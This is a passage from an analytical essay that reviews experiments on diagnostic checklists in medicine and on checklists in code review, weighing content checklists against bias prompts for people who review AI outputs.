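If knowledge matters as much as Norman and his colleagues think, teaching doctors about diseases should make them harder to mislead. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues tested this with 91 second-year residents at eight teaching hospitals in Brazil (*‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, 2020).

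The residents began with a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, with the topic assigned at random. They worked through each case using guided reflection, which included noting which expected findings were absent and which signs would distinguish one disease from another. Then they compared their answers with those of four experts.

A week later, the residents judged how likely a given diagnosis was in several cases. One was either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. They then diagnosed six new cases, three that looked like the bowel disease and three that looked like hepatitis, but all six had other causes. Scores run from 0 to 1.

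| Residents | Cases resembling the disease just seen | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 44 whose training covered diseases like the one just seen | 0.40 (trained on these) | 0.36 (not trained on these) |
| 47 whose training covered the other complaint | 0.24 (not trained on these) | 0.41 (trained on these) |

On the cases meant to mislead them, residents with the relevant training scored 0.16 higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27) and gave the misleading diagnosis half as often. The residents without it had instead received training relevant to the other cases. They scored 0.05 higher than the first group on those, so training may have helped there too, though chance could explain the difference.

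Bias and ignorance seem to be two causes of error that work together. Having just seen a case of hepatitis appeared to mislead residents without the relevant training, who scored 0.24 on misleading cases and 0.36 on the others. Ignorance alone wouldn't explain that difference. Residents with the relevant training scored 0.40 and 0.41, which suggests that knowledge about diseases can counter the bias, perhaps because knowing the distinguishing signs gives a doctor a reason to resist the diagnosis they saw recently. These comparisons are between different residents and the paper doesn't test them, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

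The other experiment that Mamede published that year supports the same conclusion. Mamede and colleagues used a similar procedure to mislead 62 residents in Rotterdam, then tested their knowledge by giving them two seconds to decide whether a symptom belonged to a disease. Across four cases, the better-informed half had given the misleading diagnosis 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.97 times for the rest. Both halves had spent about 80 seconds on each case, so the better-informed residents didn't succeed by thinking for longer. But the experiment didn't assign knowledge at random, so they may have been better doctors in other ways.

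Errors from bias and errors from missing knowledge may also feel different to the person making them. In 2021, another experiment induced availability bias in 117 residents. They spent 115 seconds on a misleading diagnosis, the same as on a correct one, and 136 seconds on other wrong answers. This result was exploratory and could be due to chance. If it is real, a reviewer who lacks knowledge may hesitate and look for help, whereas a biased reviewer feels no need for any. A checklist that people consult only when in doubt would then not help biased reviewers, even if it contained the fact they needed.

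Residents who had the training still scored only 0.40 on the misleading cases, and two hours of training covered a single complaint. They also had to learn the material a week before they used it. A content checklist takes much less effort because it gives people the facts when they need them.

### Trials of content checklists

The most impressive result comes from a 2013 trial by Sibbald and colleagues, which the AHRQ brief summarises. Cardiology fellows (doctors training as heart specialists) made an average of 0.39 errors in reading heart tracings with a checklist and 1.04 without one, a reduction of more than 60%. These doctors read tracings all the time, so the checklist probably reminded them what to look at more than it taught them anything new.

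Less experienced doctors may gain more from checklists. Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer (*Finding and fixing mistakes*, 2014) asked 44 clinicians, from novices to experts, to interpret ten tracings and then check their interpretations with a checklist. Clinicians at every level found and fixed mistakes, but novices benefited disproportionately. The checklist helped clinicians who said they reasoned mainly by intuition as much as those who said they reasoned mainly by analysis, whereas on the bias account one might expect the intuitive group to gain more. However, part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, which people can do without a checklist.

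Sibbald also tested a checklist for examining the heart, with a smaller effect. Internal medicine residents diagnosed 46% of cases correctly before using it and 51% afterwards, and they improved only if they could go back for more information while using it. A list of heart sounds is little use to someone who can't listen to the heart again, and reviewers who have only an AI's written report face the same limit.

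Students may need more help with searching an X-ray than with medical knowledge. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, gave 40 medical students a short lecture on chest X-rays and then 18 X-rays to read. Half of the students had a checklist of the parts of the image, such as the heart, the ribs and the lungs, with common pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses for each part. On the 13 X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities and the others found 41.9%, a difference of roughly one abnormality for every four X-rays. On X-rays with a single abnormality, the checklist made almost no difference (27.5% against 25.0%).

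This pattern is consistent with the checklist reducing search satisficing, because a student who would otherwise stop after finding one abnormality still has the rest of the list to go through. The evidence is only suggestive, since just three of the X-rays had a single abnormality. Experienced radiologists may not benefit in the same way. Kok and colleagues cite a study by Berbaum in which a checklist interfered with how radiologists normally read an image. Seven of the 20 students with the checklist thought it was incomplete and worried that it could mislead the reader. For instance, someone prompted to look for rib fractures might overlook other problems with the ribs.

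All of these trials used tests. Ely and a colleague named Graber (not the Graber of the 2011 checklists) tried Ely's lists of possible diagnoses with 14 doctors and 100 patients in a hospital emergency department and a same-day clinic in Iowa. Half of the doctors worked as usual. The others examined the patient, stated their diagnosis and then read aloud a list of possible causes of the patient's complaint, usually in front of the patient. The lists averaged 22 items. A month later the researchers checked what had been wrong with each patient.

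Doctors with the lists had an average error rate of 11.2%, and doctors without them 17.8%. There were only 17 errors in the trial, so chance could easily explain the difference. Ely and Graber calculated that a proper test would need 230 patients in each group. They also assumed that ten patients they couldn't reach had received the right diagnosis. Eight of those ten had seen doctors without lists, so the assumption may have hidden some of the benefit.

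How the doctors used the lists is more informative than the error rates. Doctors with a list considered 6.5 possible diagnoses per patient, while the others considered 3.4. Yet using the list corrected the diagnosis for only one of the 53 patients in the checklist group. The doctor had blamed kidney failure for that patient's swollen legs until the list brought the patient's medicines to mind. One patient in 53 is about two percentage points, so reading the lists can't account for most of the 6.6-point gap. Considering more diagnoses isn't enough if the doctor sees no reason to prefer one of them, which is presumably why Mamede's training concentrated on the signs that distinguish diseases.

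### The price in false alarms

In Iowa the lists did no visible harm. No doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis, and only one patient had an extra test. But a list of possible problems can lead people to see problems that aren't there.

*A checklist manifesto* (Nickerson, Taub and Shah, 2020) gives the clearest example. The researchers randomly assigned 165 emergency medicine residents in New York to interpret ten heart tracings from patients who had fainted, with or without a checklist of heart problems that cause fainting. Among the 100 residents who finished, the two groups had similar overall scores. When the researchers looked at individual conditions afterwards, they found that the checklist group had done much better on some and much worse on others.

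| Tracing | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Heart block recognised | 78% | 100% |
| Brugada syndrome recognised | 78% | 96% |
| Long QT recognised | 68% | 86% |
| Normal tracing read as abnormal | 35% | 72% |

Heart block is a fault in the signal that makes the heart beat, and the other two conditions can cause dangerous heart rhythms, so catching them matters. The trouble is that in ordinary work most tracings may be normal. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tracings show heart block and the other 950 are normal, and that the residents' rates apply to all of them:

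- Without the checklist, readers catch 0.78 × 50 = 39 cases and raise 0.35 × 950 ≈ 332 false alarms.
- With the checklist, they catch all 50 cases and raise 0.72 × 950 = 684 false alarms.

The checklist adds 11 catches and about 350 false alarms, or 32 for each extra catch. The share of alarms that are real falls from about 10% to 7%. This could still be worthwhile if a false alarm takes a cardiologist one minute and a missed heart block kills the patient. It would not be worthwhile if each false alarm put a patient through days of tests.

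The checklist may have made the residents more willing to report disease without making them much better at recognising it. Signal detection theory measures ability separately from willingness to report, using d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For Brugada syndrome, d′ is 0.77 + 0.39 = 1.16 without the checklist and 1.75 − 0.58 = 1.17 with it, so the residents' ability appears unchanged, although they recognised the syndrome far more often. For long QT, d′ falls from 0.85 to 0.50. Ability does appear to improve for heart block, where the hit rate with the checklist was 100%. The formula has no finite value at 100%, but even a hit rate of 99% would raise d′ from 1.16 to 1.74. These figures are rough, because the residents had to name a condition, not just call a tracing abnormal, but they show why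 a higher detection rate alone is weak evidence that a checklist works.

A 2022 study by Staal and colleagues in Rotterdam is more reassuring about normal tracings. First-year residents in general practice read nine tracings, three of them normal, and read the same nine again a week later with a checklist. One group's checklist covered the elements of a tracing that a reader should examine. The average score on normal tracings was 0.64 out of 1 for all residents in the first week, and 0.73 in the second week for the group with this content checklist. If the checklist had caused over-reading on the scale seen in New York, the score should have dropped sharply.

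The improvement could be due to chance or practice, since everyone had seen the tracings before and no group read them twice without a checklist. Dutch general practice trainees also learn to use this checklist, so it may have changed little about how they worked.

The results may differ because the lists had different kinds of content. The New York list named diseases, which could lead readers to find one of them, while the Rotterdam list named parts of the tracing, which can turn out to be normal. The other trials don't settle the matter. Kok's checklist named both, and students who used it read 37.5% of normal X-rays correctly, compared with 32.5% for those without it. But there were only two normal X-rays, and both groups saw disease in most of their readings of them. Ely's lists named only diseases and led to almost no extra tests, perhaps because an experienced doctor with the patient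 in the room can quickly dismiss an unlikely diagnosis.

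## Direct comparisons of the two kinds of checklist

Content checklists did somewhat better than bias prompts in separate trials, but those trials used different people and cases. Sibbald's cardiology fellows read heart tracings, while the volunteers who tried the SLOW mnemonic solved written cases designed to trick them. A fair comparison gives both kinds of checklist to similar people working on the same cases. Two experiments have done this, one with medical students and one with trainee doctors. A third compared a list of possible diagnoses with a general instruction to think of alternatives, and also tested what happens when the right answer isn't on the list.

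### Five written cases

Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013), in *Effects of the use of differential diagnosis checklist and general de-biasing checklist*, gave five written cases to 188 medical students in their fourth to sixth years. The students named the three most likely diagnoses immediately after reading, then answered again with each checklist in turn. Ninety-one used the debiasing checklist first, and 97 used the differential diagnosis checklist first.

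The debiasing checklist was the general one by Ely and colleagues, and the differential diagnosis checklist resembled their lists of possible causes.

*Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, a systematic review (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, 2022), reports that students on average got 60% of the cases right at first, 62% with the debiasing checklist and 67% with the differential diagnosis checklist. Only the rise to 67% was statistically significant. Over five cases, each student got on average about a third of a case more right with the differential diagnosis checklist, and a tenth of a case more with the debiasing checklist.

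These averages combine gains and losses. According to the AHRQ brief, the list of diagnoses helped on difficult cases, and the debiasing checklist didn't help on either kind. On easy cases, using a checklist lowered accuracy. This makes sense, because a student whose first answer is right can't improve it and may change it to a wrong one. On difficult cases, more first answers are wrong, so a new suggestion can help more often. Someone who used a checklist on every AI output might therefore lose on the easy ones some of what they gained on the hard ones.

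However, published accounts of this result conflict. Sibbald, who ran the next experiment, and his co-authors write that the list of diagnoses had an advantage only on easy cases in one of Shimizu's groups and only on difficult cases in the other. If they are right, the pattern changed with the order of the checklists and may be noise. The researchers who ran the third experiment interpret Shimizu's results as AHRQ does.

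Everyone answered first without a checklist, so the gains could come partly from taking a second look. This effect is probably small, since students also took another look with the debiasing checklist and gained only two points. A bigger problem with the design is that students who saw the list of diagnoses first could still remember it when they used the debiasing checklist, so their answers at that stage don't measure the effect of the debiasing checklist alone.

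The debiasing checklist was also partly unusable because it includes items on taking a complete history and examining the patient, which nobody can do with a written case. This put it at a disadvantage against the other checklist, which suggested answers.

### Twenty heart tracings

Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*. Several members of the team, including Norman, Monteiro and Zwaan, had already argued that missing knowledge causes most errors, so a better result for the content checklist would have supported their view.

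They recruited 40 novices, who were first-year residents in emergency or internal medicine, and 21 experienced trainees in cardiology. Everyone watched the same lesson on reading heart tracings and a presentation on diagnostic error. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three groups. All three were told to check their readings carefully, and two of them also had a checklist:

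| Group | What the checklist contained |
|---|---|
| Control | No checklist |
| Debiasing | Was I comprehensive? Did I consider the flaws of heuristic thinking? Did a bias affect my judgment? Was it anchoring, availability, confirmation, search satisficing or framing? What is the worst case? |
| Content | Rate, rhythm, axis (the direction of the heart's electrical activity), hypertrophy (thickened muscle), ischaemia (poor blood supply), intervals |

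The debiasing group also studied definitions and examples of the five biases, and every group practised on six tracings with the answers provided. The participants were therefore much better prepared than the doctors in the SLOW trial.

The test had 20 tracings, each with a line or two about the patient. Participants typed a reading, then saw their group's instructions on a new screen and could revise the reading. Ten tracings were neutral. Five came with a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as a nurse's worry about atrial fibrillation in a patient who didn't have it, meant to trigger confirmation bias. The other five had more than one important abnormality, meant to trigger search satisficing. The tracings with a wrong suggestion are the most similar to AI review, because the reader starts with somebody else's answer.

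The table shows the average number of errors per tracing. A missed diagnosis counted as an error, and so did a wrong one.

| Readers and tracings | Control | Debiasing | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, neutral | 1.13 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Novices, wrong suggestion | 1.84 | 1.75 | 1.34 |
| Novices, several abnormalities | 2.60 | 2.25 | 2.36 |
| Experienced, neutral | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Experienced, wrong suggestion | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
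| Experienced, several abnormalities | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.29 |

Neither checklist did significantly better than the control instruction. The debiasing checklist did not significantly reduce errors even on the tracings meant to trigger two biases that it named.

The paper gives two different F values for the overall comparison of the three groups, 0.61 (p = 0.55) in one passage and 0.26 (p = 0.77) in another. Sibbald and colleagues published a correction in March 2019, but it only restores a missing graph. An F value compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, and a value near 1 is about what chance would produce. Both values are well below 1, so neither is evidence that the groups differ.

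People revised only 97 of 1,220 readings (8%) at the checking stage. The revised readings averaged 1.87 errors before revision and 1.86 after, so the revisions together removed about one error. Monteiro's residents had been about as reluctant to revise. Al-Khafaji and colleagues reported that emergency residents who used a reflection mnemonic, ACT, changed 13% of their diagnoses without becoming more accurate.

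At first glance, both checklists seem to have reduced novices' errors by about 14%. Averaged over all 20 tracings, novices made 1.68 errors per tracing in the control group, 1.44 with the debiasing checklist and 1.45 with the content checklist.

But revision can't explain this gap, because the readings that novices revised went from 1.92 errors to 2.06. The gap must have existed before they reached the checking screen. Practising with a checklist may have improved novices' first readings, or the control group may have happened to contain weaker readers. That group had only 11 novices, so two people who each made 1.3 extra errors per tracing would account for the whole difference. The researchers did not analyse first readings separately, because after the first few tracings people already knew what their checklist would ask.

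In the table, novices who saw a wrong suggestion made 1.84 errors per tracing in the control group, 1.75 with the debiasing checklist and 1.34 with the content checklist. If the difference is real, it would suggest that a list of things to inspect protects people from bias better than a warning about bias. That would agree with Mamede's experiments, in which knowledge of the relevant diseases made residents harder to mislead.

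There are several reasons not to trust it. The difference between 1.84 and 1.34 rests on 55 readings by 11 people and 75 readings by 15 people. If every reading were independent, the standard error would be

√(1.41²/55 + 1.31²/75) ≈ 0.24,

where 1.41 and 1.31 are the standard deviations in the two groups. The difference of 0.50 is only just over twice that. But one person's five readings are not independent, because a weak reader tends to do badly on all of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

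The table also contains twelve comparisons between a checklist and the control group. If neither checklist had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Experienced trainees showed the opposite pattern on the same tracings, with 0.40 errors in the control group and 0.60 with the content checklist. Sibbald and colleagues found no significant evidence that the checklists' effect depended on experience, so there was little reason to single out the novices.

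The lack of an overall effect is also only weak evidence that checklists don't work. The experiment had 61 people in three groups, and the researchers accept that it may have been too small. They point out that Sibbald's earlier trial, in which the same content checklist greatly reduced errors, used harder tracings with almost three times as many errors per case. As in Shimizu's experiment, there may have been fewer errors for the checklist to correct because the cases were easier.

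The researchers counted missed and wrong diagnoses together, which could also hide an effect. A checklist that prevented one miss but caused one false alarm would appear to have done nothing. Nickerson's trial in New York suggests that a checklist can reduce misses while adding false alarms.

The results on the tracings meant to trigger search satisficing are hard to interpret for a similar reason. People averaged 1.82 errors per tracing, compared with 0.67 on the neutral tracings, and the researchers take this as a sign that they had induced bias. But a tracing with several important abnormalities gives a reader more diagnoses to miss, so the error count could rise without any bias.

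An earlier comparison was more favorable to the content checklist. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (2015), an eye-tracking study by Sibbald and others, cardiology residents corrected 0.27 errors per tracing with the checklist and 0.04 with a prompt to think analytically. They also looked more closely at the important parts of the tracing when they used the checklist. The prompt didn't ask about biases, so the study doesn't directly test a debiasing checklist, but it suggests that people can correct more errors when told where to look than when told to think analytically.

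A checklist changes little when people get it after the first reading. Sibbald and colleagues discuss giving it to them beforehand, and cite an older experiment by Norman's group in which people made more errors when they went through the features of a tracing systematically before forming a hypothesis.

The content checklist in these experiments also gave readers very little content. An item such as "intervals" helps only someone who already knows what a normal interval looks like. Similarly, the item "prices" would not help a reviewer who has never heard of share splits. The next experiment used a checklist of the possible answers.

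### Whether the answer is on the list

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested 90 fourth-year medical students at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath, played by an actor in short videos. The students chose from 30 tests, such as an X-ray or a recording of the heart, before giving a diagnosis and saying how confident they were.

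The researchers assigned the students at random. Thirty students only gave a final diagnosis. Another 31 had a general prompt, which told them to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before deciding. The other 29 had the same prompt and an alphabetical list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness. One version of the list included the right diagnosis for three of the six patients, and a second version included it for the other three, so each patient was tested both with and without the right diagnosis on the list. The researchers warned students that the answer might not be on the list.

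| Help given | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among those written down | Confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | not recorded | 59 | 2:59 |
| Prompt | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3:28 |
| Prompt and list with the answer | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3:52 |
| Prompt and list without the answer | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4:20 |

The prompt alone made no significant difference. It never mentions bias, so it isn't a debiasing checklist, but it asks for the search for alternatives that a debiasing checklist is supposed to trigger. A list that included the answer raised accuracy by 26 percentage points compared with no help, and Kämmer and colleagues estimate the gain at 23 points (95% confidence interval 11 to 34) after adjusting for case difficulty. They did not find that the benefit was limited to difficult cases, although AHRQ's account of Shimizu's experiment suggests it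 would be.

With the list, the Berlin students more often had the right diagnosis among those they considered. They wrote down between three and four diagnoses whether or not they had the list, and ordered about the same number of tests. In Iowa, doctors with Ely's lists considered nearly twice as many diagnoses as doctors without them, but this changed only one diagnosis.

The results for the list without the answer are less certain. Students wrote down the right diagnosis about as often with this list (66%) as with the prompt alone (69%), so the list doesn't seem to have stopped them from thinking of it. But they chose it less often as their final answer. If students picked their final answer from the diagnoses they had written down, they chose the right one in about 65% of the cases where they had thought of it (0.43/0.66), compared with 77% for students with only the prompt and 84% for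 students whose list included it. Perhaps students took a diagnosis less seriously when it wasn't on the list. Similarly, a reviewer of the share analysis whose list mentions losses, dividends and typing errors might think of a share split and then dismiss it because it isn't listed.

### How complete a list has to be

These figures allow a rough estimate of how complete a list must be to do more good than harm. Let *coverage*, c, be the share of cases in which the list names the right answer. Students were right 75% of the time when it did and 43% of the time when it didn't, so their average accuracy would be

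0.75c + 0.43(1 − c) = 0.43 + 0.32c.

Students with no help were right 49% of the time. The list matches that when 0.43 + 0.32c = 0.49, which gives c = 0.06/0.32, or about 19%. Students with the prompt alone were right 53% of the time, and the list matches that when c = 0.10/0.32, or about 31%.

Students with a list also had the prompt. So 31% is the coverage at which adding a list to the prompt becomes worthwhile, and 19% is where the prompt and list together become better than having neither. Accuracy would be 59% at 50% coverage and about 69% at 80% coverage.

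Both thresholds are low, so even a content checklist that leaves out half of the possible answers could help. But the thresholds are uncertain, because the six-point loss from a deficient list, compared with no help, was not statistically significant (p = 0.60) and might not be real. If a deficient list does no harm, any coverage above zero is better than no help.

In the adjusted estimates, the loss is three points and the gain is 23, which lowers the first threshold to 0.03/0.26, or about 12%. But the confidence interval for the loss extends to 15 points. A loss that large, with the same gain, would raise the threshold to 0.15/0.38, or about 39%. A checklist designer should therefore aim well above 31%.

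The formula also assumes that accuracy on uncovered cases stays at 43% however complete the list is, which may not be true. The students' list left out the answer half the time, and they knew it might. A reviewer whose checklist has been right for months may trust it more and do worse when it leaves out the answer. If so, improving a list's coverage would lower accuracy on the cases it still misses.

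Each patient in the experiment had exactly one right diagnosis, while an AI output can have several flaws or none. The break-even figures therefore leave out the false alarms that a list might cause on sound work. They also weight all errors equally, although the flaws nobody has thought to list could be the most serious.

### Confidence without accuracy

Having a list raised students' confidence by about ten points after adjustment, whether or not the answer was on it, and both increases were statistically significant. Students with no help rated their confidence at 59 on average and were right 49% of the time. Students whose list lacked the answer rated theirs at 68 and were right 43% of the time. If one reads the scale as a percentage, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 10 points to 25.

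This could be a worse problem for reviewers than a small loss of accuracy. A reviewer who feels reassured after working through 17 possibilities may sign off instead of asking a colleague or requesting the raw data, and the people who rely on the review may take the completed checklist as evidence that the work is sound.

However, Kämmer and colleagues found no significant change in *self-monitoring*, which they measured as how much more confident a student was in right answers than in wrong ones. They had only six cases per student, so they could easily have missed a change.

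Kämmer and colleagues tested students on typical cases of common diseases. They suspect that the students found some cases hard because they hadn't yet learned enough, which is when a list of answers should help most. More experienced people may need it less. *Diagnostic Errors*, a 2022 study of trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery, found no significant difference in errors between those who used differential diagnosis checklists and those who didn't (p = 0.56), although the checklist group made slightly fewer.

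### Pooling the trials

The individual experiments are small, so combining them should give a more precise answer. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, collected 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 participants. The experiments tested tools meant to improve the reasoning of medical students and professionals at work, a broader category than checklists.

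At first the results varied too much to summarise well. About 70% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. This share fell to 38% when Staal and colleagues removed three studies in which people had trained with the tool before the test. Across the remaining 26 studies, they found a small improvement in accuracy (effect size g = 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

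Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a normal curve, a g of 0.20 means that the average person with a tool does better than about 58% of the people without one.

Suppose that doctors get 6 out of 10 cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 cases. Then g = 0.20 equals 0.3 of a case, or one more correct diagnosis in every 33 cases. The confidence interval runs from about one in 67 to one in 23. Staal and colleagues call this effect small but clinically important and suggest that hospitals could use such tools routinely. Whether it is important for AI review depends on how much harm an error does and how long the tool takes to use.

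They also compared subgroups of studies and found no significant differences, but the data are too imprecise to show that the kind of tool doesn't matter. The confidence interval for all 26 studies implies a standard error of about 0.05. If those studies were divided into two equally informative halves, one of content checklists and one of debiasing tools, each half would have a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between them would have one of about 0.10. The two kinds would have to differ by about 0.19, nearly as much as the whole average effect, for the difference to be significant.

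If content checklists really had an effect of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 of debiasing tools, the analysis would still miss the difference about seven times in ten. To show that two tools are equally effective, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a difference that large.

In their review, Al-Khafaji and colleagues found 25 different checklists in 30 articles and classified them by the kinds of items they contained. "Tasks" were actions, such as taking a history or calculating the heart rate, and "cognitive" items concerned thinking. Fourteen studies had tested whether a checklist reduced errors. Checklists with tasks reduced errors in five of seven studies, and checklists with cognitive items did so in four of ten.

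The review's categories don't match the distinction between content and debiasing, so this result doesn't show that content checklists work better. The review counts both lists of possible diagnoses and questions about bias as cognitive. It counts Ely's general checklist under both headings, because that checklist covers both taking a history and checking for bias.

The same 14 studies give a clearer result when sorted by whether the checklist concerned the subject matter or the doctor's own thinking. Shimizu's experiment and Sibbald's 2019 experiment appear in both columns.

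| Studies | Content checklist improved accuracy | Checklist about thinking improved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All designs | 7 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| Randomised trials only | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 |

Content checklists look much better in the first row, but that row includes studies in which people answered before and after seeing a checklist, so some of the gains could come from taking a second look. Four of the seven successes came from Sibbald and his collaborators. Another of the seven was a retrospective study of patients with abdominal pain in an emergency department, where diagnoses were right about 95% of the time with a checklist and 82% to 86% without one. That is a large difference in real patients, but they weren't randomly assigned, and the checklist came with an algorithm. The second row is a fairer comparison but has too few trials to support strong conclusions.

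The only success for a checklist about thinking came in Chew's study of medical students, who scored 18.5 out of 50 with a mnemonic called TWED (threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors, such as tiredness) and 12.5 without it. In a similar study the following year, with ten cases, the students who used TWED did better on the first five cases but not overall. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a narrative review from January 2026, still uses TWED as its example of how a checklist can make doctors question their first diagnosis.

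### Choosing between them

From the evidence available in 2020, AHRQ judged that content checklists seemed "more promising" than process checklists, but that few studies had tested either. This still seems right. The Berlin experiment strengthens the case for content checklists, but they must often contain the answer.

Someone who has to give AI reviewers a one-page checklist today should therefore fill it with known flaws and places to look, provided they have some evidence that the list would cover well over a third of the flaws reviewers meet. Without that evidence, the choice is less clear. In Sibbald's 2019 experiment, a list of headings did no better than five questions about bias, and neither did better than telling people to check their work.

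The experiments give little reason to expect that a reviewer who asks "Was my judgment affected by any bias?" will find an error that they would otherwise have missed. But they don't show that debiasing checklists are useless, because they were too small to rule out a modest benefit and Shimizu's version included questions that students couldn't act on.

All three experiments also tested students or trainees. The only evidence on more experienced people comes from Sibbald's cardiology trainees, who made slightly more errors with either checklist than without one, although chance could explain the difference. The results are therefore a better guide for reviewers working outside their own field than for specialists.

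None of the three experiments included guided reflection, which has the best record among the remedies for bias. The prompt in Berlin came close, since it made students write down and rank their diagnoses, but it did not ask for the evidence for and against each one. A list of likely flaws might work best if reviewers also had to record the evidence for and against each flaw. That might also help with deficient lists, if it led reviewers to judge an unlisted explanation by the evidence and not by its absence from the list.

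## Checklists in code review and scientific peer review

The doctors and students in the medical trials had to work out a diagnosis themselves, whereas people who check AI outputs have to find what is wrong with finished work. Programmers do the same when they review a colleague's code, and so do scientists when they review a paper for a journal. Much of the material is similar too, since people often ask AI systems to write code or analyse data.

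The experiments below are relevant to a cause of error that the medical debate mostly leaves out. A reviewer may know enough and reason well but still miss a flaw because they never looked for it, like the reviewer who didn't plot the share prices. None of the experiments tested a debiasing checklist, so they can't show whether one works better than a content checklist.

### Reading code with a checklist

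In 1976, Fagan described a highly structured process for programmers to inspect each other's code, which included a meeting. Most organisations now use a lighter process, in which a colleague reads a proposed change at a time that suits them and leaves comments.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes mixed results from several experiments on the older kind of inspection, which compared people who had a checklist with people who read however they liked. Oladele and Adedayo found that students with a checklist spotted more problems and raised half as many false alarms. Akinola and Osofisan, who also tested students, found no significant difference. Porter and colleagues, and Lanubile and Visaggio, also found no significant difference in the number of defects people found in software requirements, the documents that describe what a program should do.

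A checklist might fail to help because the reviewer already has too much to keep in mind. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) describes code review as often exceeding working memory, since the reviewer has to build a mental model of the program and follow a fault across several files. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites an experiment in which reviewers with more working memory were better at finding faults spread over several places. Larger and more complex changes also led to worse reviews. Gonçalves, who studied how reviewers understand code in *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), has also studied with colleagues whether an explicit strategy improves reviews and whether mental load explains the effect. A strategy could reduce the load by telling the reviewer what to do next, but a long list of questions could add to it.

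Reading order also affects what reviewers find. In another experiment from the 2021 literature review, some reviewers started with the tests, the code that checks whether the program works. They found more defects in the tests than other reviewers did, and the same proportion of defects in the program itself. They had no extra knowledge or warning about bias, so the reading order probably changed how much attention they paid to the tests.

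### An instruction to look

An experiment by Braz and colleagues best separates the effect of reviewers' attention from the effect of their knowledge. They asked 150 volunteers, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that registered users for a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the code. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

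The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group received no special instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instruction and a checklist adapted from one by the security foundation OWASP. The longer version had 22 items, some irrelevant to this code, and the shorter had seven relevant ones.

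| Group | People | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Told to look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Told to look, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Told to look, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 people is 68%.)

Telling people to look for security flaws helped them find many more, and neither checklist clearly added to that effect. Counting both flaws together, people with no special instructions found 8 of a possible 66 (12%), while the other three groups found 127 of 234 (54%), about four and a half times the rate. Braz and colleagues say the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

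The instruction contained almost no knowledge that would help with these flaws, and it didn't ask people to question their reasoning. Since the researchers had assigned the groups at random, many people in the first group could presumably have found the flaws if they had been looking for them. Their own explanations support this. Nine said they missed the logging flaw because they were focusing on something other than security, six said they overlooked the code containing it, and only four said they lacked the knowledge.

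Search satisficing, which here means stopping after finding one flaw, can't explain much of the difference. Nobody in the first group found both flaws, so those who found one may have stopped there. Braz and colleagues tested this by counting everyone who found one flaw as having found both. Even then, only 8 of the 33 (24%) would have found each flaw.

Someone who believes that bias causes most errors could reply that these reviewers were biased too, since a few said they had assumed security was somebody else's job. Someone who favours content checklists could call the instruction a one-item content checklist. Both descriptions are reasonable, but most of the improvement required neither kind of checklist.

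People who were looking for flaws still needed the knowledge to recognize them. Of the 41 people who had only the instruction, 16 missed the MD5 flaw, and seven of those blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. Six people who missed it despite having a checklist gave the same reason. One of them had considered MD5 during the review and thought it was a good choice. The checklist seems to have directed people to the algorithm without giving all of them the knowledge to judge it. An item with a warning that MD5 is no longer safe might have worked better.

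The experiment is too small to show that checklists are useless. People with the short checklist found 57% of the flaws, compared with 54% for people who had only the instruction. If every judgment were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about 12 points worse with the checklist to 19 points better. The true interval is probably wider because each person made two judgments. The researchers chose the sample size to test the instruction, not the checklists.

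The study also couldn't show whether reviewers told to concentrate on security would overlook ordinary bugs, because the researchers had tried to remove every other problem from the code. They didn't compare false alarms either. *First Come First Served* (2022) cites a somewhat reassuring experiment in which reviewers saw an earlier comment pointing out a bug. The comment didn't lead them to look for similar bugs and overlook other kinds. However, a comment about one bug is a weaker prompt than an instruction about the whole review.

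The effect may also be smaller in daily work. A volunteer who hears that researchers are interested in security can guess that there is something to find, but a reviewer who has followed the same instruction for two hundred sound outputs has less reason to search hard.

### Reminding peer reviewers

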